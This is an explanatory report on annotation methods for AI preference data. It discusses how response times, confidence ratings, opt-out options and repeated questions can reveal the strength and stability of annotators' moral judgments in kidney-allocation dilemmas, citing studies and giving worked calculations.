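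Response times are more useful when preferences are strong. Between r = 1 and r = 2, the quick person's choices barely change, but their mean time falls by more than a third. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* compares how much an answer reveals about r with and without its response time. In one case with a = 1, its formulas give an answer at r = 0 a weight of 1 either way. At r = 2, the weight is 0.07 without times and about 0.48 with them. The paper's simulations also showed that times added little when preferences were weak and much more when they were strong.

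Response times can help to sort close calls from clear cases, but they are poor at distinguishing a case that deserves 50/50 from one that deserves 70/30. This limits their usefulness for studying moral uncertainty, which is likely to be greatest in close calls.

The table shows why developers should not compare raw times across people. The cautious person with a clear preference (r = 1) chooses A 98% of the time and takes 1.93, almost twice as long as the quick person with no preference. At r = 2 the cautious person almost never chooses B, yet takes as long as the quick person choosing at random. Softening the labels of whoever took longest would most distort the near-certain answers of cautious people.

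### Separating preference from caution

With enough answers from one person, a developer can estimate both r and a. Suppose an annotator sees the same pair 20 times without remembering it, chooses A 17 times and takes an average of 2 seconds to decide. Her average choice is (17 − 3) / 20 = 0.7, so r/a = 0.7 / 2 = 0.35. The choice formula gives 2ar = log(17/3), so ar is about 0.87. Multiplying ar by r/a gives r² = 0.30, and dividing ar by r/a gives a² = 2.5. Her preference strength is therefore about 0.55 and her threshold about 1.6.

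This calculation fails if she chooses A all 20 times, because the choice formula then gives an infinite ar. In most annotation data she would see the pair only once, so the developer would have to estimate her threshold from her answers to other cases, assuming that she is equally cautious about all of them. That assumption is doubtful if some cases concern kidneys and others concern white lies. Sawarni and colleagues describe the threshold as reflecting both the task and the individual.

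*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger assumption that all annotators share the same threshold, though their preferences may differ. The threshold is estimated mainly from the fastest answers. The method works even if each anonymous annotator answers only once, so it suits existing ways of collecting data. But if thresholds differ, as in the table above, the method could treat some people's caution as weak preference. Echenique and colleagues recognise this problem and propose adjustments.

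### Recording and cleaning the times

Echenique and colleagues observe that the standard preference data sets for language models do not yet include response times, although logging them would take little effort.

The clock should start when the whole case appears on the annotator's screen, rather than when the server sends it, and stop when they choose an answer. If annotators can revise an answer before submitting it, the software should record each click.

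Reading time is a larger problem. Sawarni and colleagues note that researchers often treat non-decision time as constant when people compare images, but that it may depend on the text in language tasks. At 200 milliseconds a word, the allowance Cummins and Cummins used, a 60-word case takes 12 seconds to read and a 120-word case takes 24. If an annotator then needs 6 seconds to decide the short case and 3 to decide the long one, the totals are 18 and 27 seconds, which makes the easier decision look much harder.

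One remedy is to show the description first and have the annotator press a key to reveal the question and answer buttons. The time after the key press is closer to the decision time, but it will still be too short if annotators can guess the question, since they will start deciding as they read. A developer can therefore record the times before and after the key press, and also time each annotator on a few factual questions about similar descriptions, such as which patient has waited longer. The developer can use the factual questions to estimate each annotator's reading speed, and from that how much of each response time was spent reading.

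Even a constant non-decision time distorts the estimates if the developer ignores it. Suppose the quick person in the table spends an extra 1.00 on reading. Dividing average choice by total time then gives 0.24 instead of 0.5 for the weaker preference and 0.65 instead of 2 for the strongest. The order stays the same, but a fourfold difference shrinks to less than threefold. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* found that using total times made little difference in simulations based on three data sets of human choices. However, the task was to identify a person's favourite option, which depends on the order of the options, while soft labels also depend on how far apart the options are.

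The screen layout should stay the same throughout, with the full case visible without scrolling, because extra searching adds to the response time. Responses from phones and computers should be analysed separately. The software should also randomise which patient appears on the left, so that a habit of clicking the left button doesn't make one patient consistently faster to choose.

People get faster as they learn a task, and later they tire. Tired annotators may slow down, or they may lower their decision thresholds and answer faster. The developer can discard the times from the first few practice cases, schedule breaks and give each annotator the cases in a different random order. If everyone saw the hardest dilemmas last, the effects of fatigue and difficulty would be impossible to separate.

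Annotators who earn a fixed amount per case also have a reason to hurry. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022), a study of moves in a board game, found that time pressure made players decide faster, while harder decisions took them longer. Researchers therefore should not compare times collected under different payment schemes or deadlines.

The developer should set rules for extreme times before looking at the results. If an annotator answers faster than anyone could read the case, both the time and the answer are suspect. Very long times are harder to interpret. If 19 answers take 8 seconds each and one takes 300 because the phone rang, the mean is almost 23 seconds. Sawarni and colleagues cap long times at a large constant, which limits this distortion but introduces a small bias. But the longest times may also come from the cases that troubled people most,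 so deleting them could remove the hesitation the developer wants to record. Logging when the annotator switches to another window would help distinguish interruptions from hesitation. When only the time is unreliable, the developer can drop it and keep the answer.

The remaining times are comparable only within one person and one type of task. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides the data into groups that share an annotator and, where necessary, a labelling session or a level of text complexity. Within each group, it uses only the order of the times. An answer that took 5 seconds ranks as a stronger preference than one that took 9, and their order would be the same if the second had taken 90. This protects against outliers and requires only that stronger preferences produce faster answers within the group. However, ranks do not show how much stronger one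 preference is than another.

Grouping by text complexity can also remove part of the signal. A case with more competing duties usually takes more words to describe, so length and moral difficulty tend to rise together. Comparing a long case only with other long cases hides any general tendency for long cases to be harder. Where possible, it is better to write easy and hard cases of the same length.

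In a useful check, Kaufmann and colleagues shuffle the response times and repeat the analysis. If the shuffled times work as well as the real ones, the real ones add nothing. Their own tests with response times used simulated annotators. These tests show that the grouping can correct for differences in speed, but not how informative real annotators' times would be.

### What times reveal without the full model

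The drift-diffusion model specifies exactly how evidence builds up, and a developer may not trust it that far. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) proved results that rest on much weaker assumptions. They assume that the difference in value between two options varies from one occasion to the next, and that a person chooses whichever option seems better at the time and answers faster when the difference seems larger. The developer doesn't need to know exactly how speed depends on the difference.

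They point out that one cannot infer a person's average preference from choices alone without making assumptions about the noise. In their example, a person chooses between a safe payment of 1 and a lottery with a 1-in-20 chance of paying 20. The person's attitude to risk varies, and they take the safe payment 60% of the time. Yet they value the lottery more on average, because when they do favour it, they favour it strongly. An annotator could similarly choose patient A six times out of ten, each time by a narrow margin, but find patient B's claim far stronger the other four times.

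Response times can rule this out, since strong preferences for B would produce fast choices of B. If p is the share of choices that go to A, and F_A(t) and F_B(t) are the shares of A and B answers that arrive by time t, then the data reveal a preference for A if

F_B(t) ≤ (p / (1 − p)) · F_A(t) at every time t

Response times show an average preference for A only if A never falls behind in a running count of the answers. Suppose people give 60 answers for A and 40 for B. If A leads 20 to 10 after five seconds and 45 to 25 after ten, and stays ahead throughout, the average preference is for A. If B leads 20 to 10 after five seconds, the result is inconclusive, even though A gets more answers in the end.

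If the noise is also symmetric, we can use response times to infer a preference between two options nobody has compared directly. Suppose patient C wins 80% of choices against patient A and 60% against patient B. If the majority's share is p, we measure the time by which a fraction (1 − p)/p of the majority's answers have arrived. That is a quarter of the answers for C over A, and two-thirds of the answers for C over B. If these times are 6 and 9 seconds, the shorter time for C over A indicates a larger advantage, so B is preferable to A. Comparing mean or median times instead could give the wrong order.

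A third result gives exact choice probabilities if the noise has the same shape for every pair. Suppose A beats C in 90% of choices and B beats C in 75%. The developer finds the time by which two-thirds (1/(2 × 0.75)) of the answers for B over C have arrived. If five-sixths of the answers for A over C have arrived by the same time, the predicted chance of choosing A over B is 0.9 × 5/6 = 0.75. The Bradley–Terry model also gives 0.75 here, but it assumes a particular shape for the noise. With different response times, the two methods' predictions would differ.

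These theorems require many answers to each pair, which can come from one person or from a population. If they come from a population, the result is its average preference, but the B answers may be fast only because quicker people favour B.

The published version of *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) reports that its methods predict choices with remarkable accuracy. *Who Likes It More?* (Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, 2025) uses response times to estimate group preferences in surveys and to measure response biases. Answering a survey is fairly close to annotation.

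### If the threshold falls as people wait

So far we have assumed that the threshold a stays constant during a decision. The model then implies that, when one person answers the same case repeatedly, their slow answers are as likely as their fast ones to match their underlying preference. Many experiments find that slow answers are less reliable. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018), in *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, proved that, when the options are fixed, slower answers are less likely to pick the option the person values more if and only if the threshold falls during the decision.

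In the notation used above, someone who prefers A and answers at time t chooses A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2r·a(t))), where a(t) is the threshold at that moment. If r = 0.5 and the threshold falls from 2 to 0.5, this probability falls from 0.88 to 0.62. A slow answer should then get a softer label than a fast answer by the same person to the same case.

Fudenberg and colleagues explain why a sensible person might lower the threshold. Someone who knows that one option is much better, but not which, should treat evenly balanced evidence as noise and keep deliberating with the same threshold. But someone who does not know how large the difference is should conclude, after a long time without a clear lead, that the options are probably about equal and further thought is not worth the time. In the second case, the best threshold eventually shrinks towards zero, roughly in proportion to 1/t,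 although it need not fall at every moment. In data on choices between consumer goods, a threshold of approximately this form described more participants than a constant one did.

In the kidney case, an annotator could answer slowly for either of two reasons. She may be convinced that passing over the wrong patient would be a grave injustice but not know which patient that is, which gives her reason to keep thinking. Or she may gradually conclude that the two patients' claims are about equal, in which case she will lower her threshold for deciding and pick one.

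Developers usually have one answer to each of many cases, where the choice between a constant and a falling threshold matters less. Slow answers come disproportionately from cases where r is small. Fudenberg and colleagues show that this is enough to make one person's slow answers less accurate on average across a range of cases, even with a constant threshold. *Dynamically Aggregating Diverse Information* (2019) generalises the link between early decisions and accuracy to people who also choose how to divide their attention.

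The pattern can reverse when people have an incentive to hurry. *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, 2015), an earlier version of the work, cites experiments in which slower answers were less accurate under normal conditions but more accurate when participants were rewarded for speed. The pattern can also reverse between people, because someone who minds spending time much less than others do will be both slower and more accurate. A developer who softened every answer that took more than, say, 20 seconds would weaken the labels of the most careful annotators.

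## Asking people how hard the case was

A long pause has many possible causes, and the annotator may be able to say which one it was. Her answer depends on how the developer asks. The table lists five questions that a developer could add to the choice between kidney patients A and B.

| Question | What it records | Extra effort | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How hard was this, from 1 to 7?" | How the decision felt | One click | Dread, long descriptions and missing facts also make a case feel hard. |
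| "How sure are you that A is right?" | Something close to her credence | A number, and some practice with the scale | People use the same number differently. |
| "Is A slightly better or clearly better?" | Preference strength | One click | She may be certain that A is only slightly better. |
| "What is your second choice?" | Which alternatives she took seriously | One click | With two options, the answer is obvious. |
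| "Would you rather not choose?" | That she has no preference she wants to act on | None, but the developer loses some choices | People decline for unrelated reasons. |

The difficulty scale is the easiest to answer because it requires no thought about probabilities, but it doesn't convert naturally into a soft label. A difficulty of 6 out of 7 could mean a probability of 0.55 for A or 0.8. The developer would have to find out which from other data, such as how often people who give a 6 later change their answers.

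A percentage is easier to translate but slower to collect. In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022) asked 248 people what small, blurry photographs showed. Each person gave the most likely label with a probability, could add a second label with its own probability, and ticked any labels that were definitely wrong. Image classifiers learned about as well from six of these annotators per photograph as from 51 who had each picked a single label. But the detailed answers took a median of 32 seconds each, against 1.8 seconds for a single label, so the method needed fewer annotators but more total time, about 192 seconds per photograph instead of 92. It would take less time for a choice between two patients, which needs only one percentage.

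Collins and colleagues also asked people to consider how 100 other crowdworkers might respond. This is a sensible way to get representative answers about photographs. In a moral survey, though, it could lead an annotator to report the share of people she expects to choose A, when the developer wants her own credence.

Ratings such as "slightly better" measure how much better one option is, not how confident the rater is. In *Empirical Evidence for Moral Bayesianism*, Cohen, Nissan-Rozen and Maril compare selfishly deceiving a friend with killing someone innocent. Many people are equally sure that both acts are wrong but think the killing is worse. A developer who wants to measure both the difference and the confidence has to ask about each separately.

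Second choices help when there are several options. In *Don't Waste a Single Annotation*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) took tweets that annotators had sorted into four attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines and collected 569 second choices for those labelled with low confidence. Adding these to soft labels that already used confidence raised a classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy out of 100, from 73.7 to 74.5. Without the confidence ratings, the second choices lowered the score slightly, from 71.0 to 70.7. Second choices seem useful mainly when one also knows how close they came to being first. In the kidney case, a second choice would be informative if the options included a third patient or a lottery.

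### Permission to flip a coin

Letting people decline to choose changes the answers of those who do choose. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) showed this with pairs of kidney patients who differed in age, alcohol consumption and number of child dependents. In the first study, 62 people answered 15 questions, and for each they could choose a patient or "flip a coin to decide who receives the kidney". Another 60 answered the same questions without the coin option.

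The first group flipped the coin in 275 of 930 answers. Discarding those flips did not reproduce the results from the group that had to choose, and neither did counting each flip as half a vote for each patient. In the group that had to choose, the more popular patient in each pair received 83% of the votes. Discarding the first group's coin flips gives 89%, and splitting them gives 77%. Both differences from the forced choices were statistically significant. If people declined to choose only when two options were about equal, as researchers often assume, a developer could use either method and get the same result as from forced choices.

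On one question, 35 of the 62 people who were offered a coin flipped it, 22 chose the more popular patient and 5 chose the other. The group without the coin chose the more popular patient by 54 to 6. Assuming the two groups were alike, about 34 of the 35 people who flipped would have picked that patient if forced to choose. On another question only 9 people flipped the coin, yet the group without it split 43 to 17. So people were more divided on the second question, even though fewer of them wanted to avoid choosing.

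An example from McElfresh and colleagues suggests why. Two patients are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. Participants who had to choose overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker, but most of those given the option to flip a coin took it. A forced choice can turn a trivial difference into a near-unanimous vote, and a soft label of 0.9 based on that vote would look like a strong moral preference.

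To study why people decline, McElfresh and colleagues built five models. In each, a person assigns every patient a value, which is a weighted sum of the patient's features. From these values she gives a score S to each possible response, and the probability of a response is

P(response) = exp(S of that response) / (sum of exp(S) over A, B and the coin)

The models differ in how they calculate the scores. In the simplest, called Min-δ, the score for choosing A is A's value minus B's, and the score for choosing B is B's value minus A's. The score for the coin is a fixed number, λ. Suppose λ is 1. If the patients have equal values, the scores are 0, 0 and 1, and she flips the coin 58% of the time. If A's value is higher by 1, she chooses A 47% of the time, B 6% and the coin 47%. If it is higher by 3, she chooses A 88% of the time and the coin 12%.

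For the second study, they gave each participant 40 randomly generated pairs of patients. They fitted the models to half of each person's answers and tested them on the other half. The table shows how many people each model fitted best. The first group leaves out 26 people who never used the coin.

| Model | The person tends to decline when | Coin allowed (106 people) | Forced to choose (132 people) |
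|---|---|---|---|
| Min-δ | the patients' values are close | 29 | 26 |
| Max-δ | the patients' values are far apart | 11 | 31 |
| Min-U | neither patient's value is high enough | 8 | 1 |
| Max-U | both patients' values are high | 22 | 1 |
| Dom | neither patient is better on every feature | 0 | 2 |

A small neural network fitted more people than any of the five explanations, 30 in the first group and 61 in the second, but it did not explain their choices and often predicted new answers poorly. A standard choice model or random guessing best fitted the people not covered by the network or the five explanations. When people could flip a coin, closeness was the most common of the five, but it was the best fit for only about a quarter of them. Max-U came second and predicted new answers about as well as closeness did. People who follow Max-U might see two deserving patients and not want to turn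 either away.

The forced choices are weak evidence about why people hesitate. Min-δ and Max-δ are opposites, yet they predicted the forced group's answers equally well. Even with the coin, each person's model was based on only 20 answers, so the counts are a rough guide.

The wording of the third option also matters. Someone who chooses to flip a coin for a kidney may be confident that a lottery is the fair way to allocate it. McElfresh and colleagues mention this possibility, and also that people may want to avoid a hard decision or personal responsibility for it. A developer could offer separate buttons for "their claims are equal", "I can't tell whose claim is stronger", "I need more information" and "I would rather not decide". A vague middle option is harder to interpret. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave people a seven-point scale with "Neither"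 in the middle. When people judged the same dilemmas a week later, about 6% of ratings had moved off "Neither" and about 5% had moved onto it, but we can't tell from the ratings whether those people had been torn, indifferent or unwilling to answer.

### Ties and options that cannot be compared

An annotator who declines to choose between A and B may think their claims are exactly equal. Or she may think that having dependents and having waited for years are such different claims that neither is stronger, but they are not equal either. Philosophers call such options incomparable.

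The small-improvement test distinguishes a tie from incomparability, because a small improvement breaks a tie but does not make incomparable options comparable. Suppose A+ is patient A with one more expected year of life, and the annotator agrees that A+ has a stronger claim than A. If she thinks A and B are tied, she should now choose A+ over B. If she still declines to choose, she did not think they were tied.

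A near-tie can look like incomparability. Suppose she declines to choose whenever two values differ by less than 1, and that A is worth 0, B 0.8 and A+ 1.2. She prefers A+ to A, but she declines to choose between A+ and B because they differ by only 0.4. The developer should therefore also improve B by the same amount. B+ is worth 2.0, so she will choose it over A. If the improvement is large enough for her to notice, she will choose the improved option in at least one of the two tests when A and B are nearly tied, but decline in both when they are incomparable.

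She also has to think the improvement should count. In the two-drinkers example, one patient is already slightly "better" and most people still flip the coin. They probably think that one drink should not decide who gets a kidney, rather than that three drinks and four are incomparable.

A morally uncertain annotator can also stay undecided throughout the test. Suppose she has a credence of 0.5 that dependents should decide the case and 0.5 that waiting time should, and believes that choosing the wrong patient would be a serious injustice. An extra year of life for A will not settle the matter for her. She declines to choose both before and after the improvement, as someone who finds the patients incomparable would, even though she thinks there is a right answer.

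A developer could separate these states by asking annotators how likely it is that A's claim is stronger, that B's is stronger, that they are equal, and that there is no fact about which is stronger. An annotator who is sure the claims are equal would put 100% on the third possibility, and one who is torn would put 50% on each of the first two. A single percentage for A would hide the difference, since both might answer 50%. Four numbers per case is a lot to ask, so this would suit a small sample of cases better than a whole data set.

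### What a choice hides

In interviews by Keswani and colleagues, six of the 20 people expressed doubt about their decisions. Four changed an opinion during the interview. When the interviewer asked for their reasons, two of the four changed their minds about whether dependents should matter. Another first said that working hours should not matter, then used them as a sign of a patient's quality of life after the transplant.

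Asking an annotator to explain a judgment can therefore change it. If the developer wants to know how hard the original judgment was, the annotator should record her choice and its difficulty before she gives any reasons. If the developer wants her considered view, she should answer again afterwards.

People also made hard cases easier by simplifying them. Some ignored small differences between the patients, or treated having one dependent the same as having two. Then they decided by whichever remaining feature mattered most, or gave each patient points. One person called a pair "really difficult" and, "in a spot of indecisiveness", decided by expected years of life. Another decided a different pair quickly because every feature they considered relevant favoured the same patient.

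A hard label, which records only the chosen option, looks the same whether the annotator decided easily or resorted to a tie-breaker in desperation. A model that infers moral priorities from such choices could also overestimate the importance of the tie-breaker. A confidence rating might not correct this if the annotator has already simplified the case, because she may be rating the easier question she answered.

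The interviews also give reason to be wary of precise self-reports. When Keswani and colleagues described several decision strategies, many people said that weighing the features came closest to what they did. They could say which features mattered more, but not by how much. If people cannot put numbers on their priorities, the difference between 70% and 73% confidence probably means little.

Each interview covered only three pairs of patients and cost at least $20, so interviews are impractical for labeling a large data set. A few interviews before the main survey could still show the developer which reasons for declining to answer the survey should list, and which facts people find missing from the cases.

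### What goes with confidence

People tend to be surer of extreme moral judgments than of moderate ones. In the pilot for Heinzelmann and Tran's *Extremists are more confident*, 79 people rated their agreement with 32 moral claims about genetic technologies and then their confidence that each answer was correct. Strong agreement and strong disagreement were both associated with high confidence (Kendall's tau, a correlation that runs from −1 to 1, was 0.63). Four more studies found the same relationship.

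Extremity and confidence are still distinct, since someone can be sure that an action is only mildly wrong. Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019), in *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, had small groups discuss issues such as abortion and found that people with moderate views and high confidence influenced whether a group reached consensus. A developer who inferred confidence from extremity would treat such people as uncertain.

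Heinzelmann and Tran caution against treating a person's certainty as evidence that the person is right. Their warning applies to how developers use confidence ratings. If an annotator is 95% sure of her answer, 0.95 may accurately record her credence. But if the developer also gives her answer more weight than a hesitant annotator's, people with extreme views will have a disproportionate influence on the model.

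Confidence helps predict whether people will change their minds. *Metacognition in moral decisions* (Vega, Mata and colleagues, 2021) found that how right a first judgment felt predicted whether people later changed it and how long they spent rethinking it. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, in which 2,159 people each judged two everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum and rated their confidence on a four-point scale. Most then saw a summary of how Reddit users had judged the dilemma or how certain those users were, and everyone answered again. People who began at the highest confidence level had 46% lower odds of changing their verdict or losing confidence than those who began at the lowest.

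Learning what others think also affects confidence. Among people who saw only how the Reddit users had divided, without any arguments, 27.3% of those in the minority changed their verdict or became less confident, compared with 7.9% of those in the majority. A developer should therefore ask for confidence before showing an annotator anyone else's answer. Among the Reddit users themselves, the majority was usually more certain when the minority was smaller than about 30%, but when opinion was nearly even, either side could be more certain.

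The same experiment shows that a short scale can reveal little about how judgments differ in confidence. Chen and colleagues chose mostly divisive dilemmas, but about 55% of the first answers were already at the top of the confidence scale, so they would all have received the same grade. A scale with more levels near the top might help, if people can use them consistently.

Confidence may also come from moral conviction, the sense that an attitude rests on a fundamental distinction between right and wrong. In a review, Skitka (2021) reports that people experience such attitudes as objectively true, and that these attitudes are comparatively resistant to influence from peers and authorities. Someone with a strong conviction about a case may be certain of her answer and stick to it even if others find the arguments evenly balanced. This is no problem if the label is meant to record her credence,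 but her certainty does not show that the case is clear.

Some evidence suggests that people's moral confidence behaves like a probability. If it does, confidence in a claim and confidence in its opposite should add up to 100%. Cohen and colleagues asked each participant about only one of the two, so that nobody could adjust one answer to fit the other, and compared the answers across people. Moral confidence came closer to adding up to 100% than desires did, and in this respect it resembled ordinary belief. A developer can run the same check. If annotators who rate "A should get the kidney" average 70% and those who rate "B should get the kidney" average 45%, the total is 115% and people are probably overstating their confidence. The check works only on averages, so it cannot show which annotators are overstating their confidence.

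### Correcting one annotator's confidence

Suppose Nadia and Leo each repeat their earlier answer about 80% of the time when they see a case again. Nadia usually says she is 70% sure, and Leo usually says 95%. Leo may treat 95% as a normal way to say that he has decided, while Nadia saves it for cases she can't imagine reconsidering. One of them may also misjudge how firm their own views are. Collins and colleagues note that even "50%" may mean different things to different annotators. If the developer used the stated numbers directly, Leo's labels would give much more weight to his chosen answers than Nadia's would to hers, though the two are equally consistent.

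Wu and colleagues try to put annotators on a common scale by using their agreement with each other. The correction has two steps, both based on Bayes' rule. The first combines the stated confidence c with a starting probability π, which is 1 divided by the number of options:

p = cπ / (cπ + (1 − c)(1 − π))

With two options, π is 0.5, so p equals c. With four options, a confidence of 70% falls to 44%. That reduction seems too large, because someone who says 70% has presumably already accounted for the number of options.

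The second step uses the annotator's record on cases that other people also judged:

corrected confidence = hp / (hp + f(1 − p))

Here h is how often she chose A when at least one other annotator chose A, and f is how often she chose A when nobody else did. The method calculates both rates separately for each level of confidence and keeps the earlier figure if there are fewer than three cases.

Suppose Nadia chooses A and says she is 70% sure. Among earlier cases where she said 70%, other people chose A in 40, and she agreed in 32 of them, so h is 0.8. In another 40 cases nobody else chose A, but she did in 16, so f is 0.4. Her corrected confidence is

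(0.8 × 0.7) / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.56 / 0.68 = 0.82

Nadia chose A in 48 of these cases, and someone agreed with her in 32, or 67%. By that standard her 70% was already about right, yet the correction raised it to 82%. This happens because the formula adds her record to her stated confidence as new evidence, rather than using it to test whether that confidence was accurate. With two options, the formula lowers her confidence only if h is smaller than f, meaning that she chooses A less often when others choose it than when they do not. It would not lower the confidence of someone who is merely overconfident. A simpler correction would replace her 70% with the observed 67%.

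In tests, the correction raised the F1 score from 74.5 to 75.2 on the vaccine tweets but lowered it from 71.1 to 70.4 on a data set that sorted COVID-19 disinformation into ten topics. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to having too few shared cases to estimate each annotator's reliability. Using confidence ratings at all helped more, adding nearly three points on both data sets. The researchers counted the lowest confidence level as 0.6 and the highest as 1 because that conversion gave the best performance.

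Wu and colleagues assume that each question in both data sets has a single correct label, so agreement with others is some evidence of reliability. They acknowledge that the method fails when poor annotators agree with each other. On moral questions, the method can also penalise someone for holding a minority view. Suppose Nadia consistently puts dependents first while the other annotators put waiting time first, so that h is 0.2 and f is 0.8. If she says she is 90% sure of A, the correction reduces this to 69%, although her certainty has not changed.

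For moral cases, the developer would do better to compare Nadia's confidence with her own later answers. If she chooses the same patient again in 80% of the cases where she reported 70% confidence, and Leo does so in 80% of the cases where he reported 95%, the developer can treat her 70% and his 95% as equally firm, even if they disagree about every patient.

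## Asking the same question again

To compare an annotator's confidence with her later answers, a developer has to show her the same case more than once. Repeating cases is also the only direct way to observe wavering and distinguish it from disagreement.

### How often people change their answers

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked members of the public to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients. Most pairs were new, but six appeared in every session. The researchers expected three of these to be easy and three to divide people. They varied which patient appeared on the left and the order of the features to make the repeated pairs harder to recognise. The analysis covers 19 people in Study One, who saw each of the six pairs once a session, and 52 in Study Two,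 who saw each pair twice a session.

Stability here means the share of a person's answers that went to the patient they chose more often. Someone who chose A eight times out of ten is 80% stable, and nobody can score below 50%. In Study Two, average stability was at least 99% on each easy pair and between 86% and 88% on the contested ones. In Study One, stability was 90% on the only pair that really divided people. Only 5 of the 52 people in Study Two never changed their answer on any of the six pairs.

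Careless clicking explains little of this. In Study Two, participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. The amount of information does not explain it either. One of the easy pairs differed on all five features, as the contested pairs did, and responses to it were still 99% stable.

The averages make people look slightly steadier than they are. Someone equally likely to choose either patient will often split ten answers unevenly, such as six to four, which counts as 60% stability. On average, this person would score 62% after ten answers and 75% after two.

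*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger version in which the patients differed on up to eight features. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions, which were about two days apart. On average, they changed their answers between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. They changed their answers less often when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other than when the features were evenly split.

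People also change their judgments of sacrificial dilemmas. When the 288 people in the study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong rated six of them again after a week, an average of 14% crossed from one side of the scale to the other. This ranged from 8% for killing a patient to give his organs to five others, to 20% for diverting poisonous gas from five workers towards one. Those who crossed moved by about 3.6 points on a seven-point scale, so most of them did not just shift slightly around the midpoint. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren (2020) expected judgments of such dilemmas to be less stable than judgments of the items on two moral questionnaires, but found them about equally stable.

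### Slow answers and close calls

If hesitation reflects wavering, people should take longer over answers they are likely to change. On the contested pairs in Study Two, people took a median of 8 seconds over answers that went against their usual choice and 6 seconds over answers that agreed with it. But when Boerstler and colleagues grouped all the answers to repeated pairs by response time, stability differed little between groups, and not significantly (p = 0.31). It was 93.1% overall and 92.1% among answers that took at least 9 seconds.

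The grouped comparison was not very sensitive. It included the easy pairs, on which almost nobody wavered at any speed, and its groups overlapped. An answer that took 9 seconds also counted among those that took at least 3 or at least 6. The comparison on contested pairs has a different weakness, because people who waver a lot supply most of the unusual answers and may be slower in general.

Keswani and colleagues reduced this problem by rescaling each person's times to run from 0 for their fastest answer to 1 for their slowest. In a regression that also included the difficulty of the pair and the complexity of the person's decision-making, moving from 0 to 1 was associated with a drop of about 8 percentage points in stability, which is a modest link. Some people also change their answers often despite responding quickly. Among those who often changed their answers, those whose priorities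 also shifted between sessions answered faster than those whose priorities held steady.

Both studies report that people waver more on difficult pairs, but neither asked people how difficult the pairs were. The researchers calculated difficulty from people's choices. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's answers, in which each patient's score was a weighted sum of features, and counted a pair as difficult if the two scores were close. On the contested pairs in Study Two, the correlation between stability and the gap in scores was 0.43.

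This method can create an artificial link between difficulty and wavering. Boerstler and colleagues fitted the weights to all of a person's answers, including those to the repeated pairs, so wavering on a pair would pull its two scores together. Keswani and colleagues avoided this by fitting the weights only to the other pairs. However, their formula uses the fitted weights without rescaling them, and someone who answers erratically gets small weights, which make every pair look close. Boerstler and colleagues avoided that problem by putting everyone's weights on a common scale. Since each study avoids the other's main weakness, together they make a fairly good case that people waver on close calls.

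They do not show that reported difficulty predicts whether an annotator will change her answer. She may find a close pair easy because she thinks either patient is an acceptable choice. Boerstler and colleagues note that an indifferent person can pick different patients on different days while following the same strategy.

### Drift

Keswani and colleagues trained a separate model on each person's choices in each session, then checked how often the models from two of a person's sessions made the same choice on new pairs. Agreement fell slightly as the time between the sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12), which suggests that people's priorities shifted gradually as well as fluctuating from session to session.

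The size of the drift is hard to judge from such models, because fitting a model to so few choices introduces error. In Study Two by Boerstler and colleagues, models from different sessions of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs, compared with 73% for models of different people. When the researchers trained models on choices generated by a perfectly consistent rule, those models still agreed only 89% of the time. Fitting error could therefore account for more than half of the apparent change within a person.

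Keswani and colleagues grouped people by whether their answers and models were stable. The 147 who were stable on both tended to rely more and more on the feature they considered most important. The 153 who were unstable on both kept changing how much weight they gave to different features. Another 55 often changed their answers although their models stayed much the same, as one would expect of people who weigh many features and often find the choice close.

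A developer can't tell from these patterns alone which answers to use. Someone who comes to rely on one feature may have worked out what matters to her, which would make her later answers better, or she may be tired of reading eight features, which would make her earlier ones better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that it is impossible to tell these explanations apart from choices alone.

Instability also makes people harder to predict. Small neural networks, each trained on one person's choices, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both counts than for people who were stable on both. For a language model trained on everyone's choices, the difference was 5 points. Part of this extra error is unavoidable, because no model can predict more than 80% of the choices of someone who picks A at random 80% of the time. But for the unstable group, errors also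 tended to increase with time since training, which is what drift would produce.

### Separating wavering from disagreement

With repeated answers, a developer can work out how much of a split comes from wavering. Count each choice of A as 1 and each choice of B as 0. If a share P of all answers goes to A, the variance of the answers is P(1 − P). If each person has their own chance p of choosing A, this variance has two parts:

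P(1 − P) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

The average of p(1 − p) measures wavering, and is zero if everyone always repeats their answer. The variance of p measures disagreement, and is zero if everyone has the same chance of choosing A.

In one contested pair from Study Two, 52.9% of answers went to A and 47.1% to B, so the total variance is 0.529 × 0.471 = 0.249. Average stability was 0.864, with a standard deviation of 0.144. A person's stability s is either p or 1 − p, and s(1 − s) equals p(1 − p) in both cases. The wavering part is therefore

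average of s(1 − s) = 0.864 × 0.136 − 0.144² = 0.097

That leaves 0.152 for disagreement. About 39% of the variance comes from people wavering and 61% from people who lean different ways.

This approximation gives everyone equal weight, although some people answered more often than others, and it treats the share of times a person chose A as their true chance of choosing it. With 10 to 20 answers per person, correcting for the limited number of answers would raise the wavering part to between 0.10 and 0.11. The calculation also counts any drift over the two weeks as wavering.

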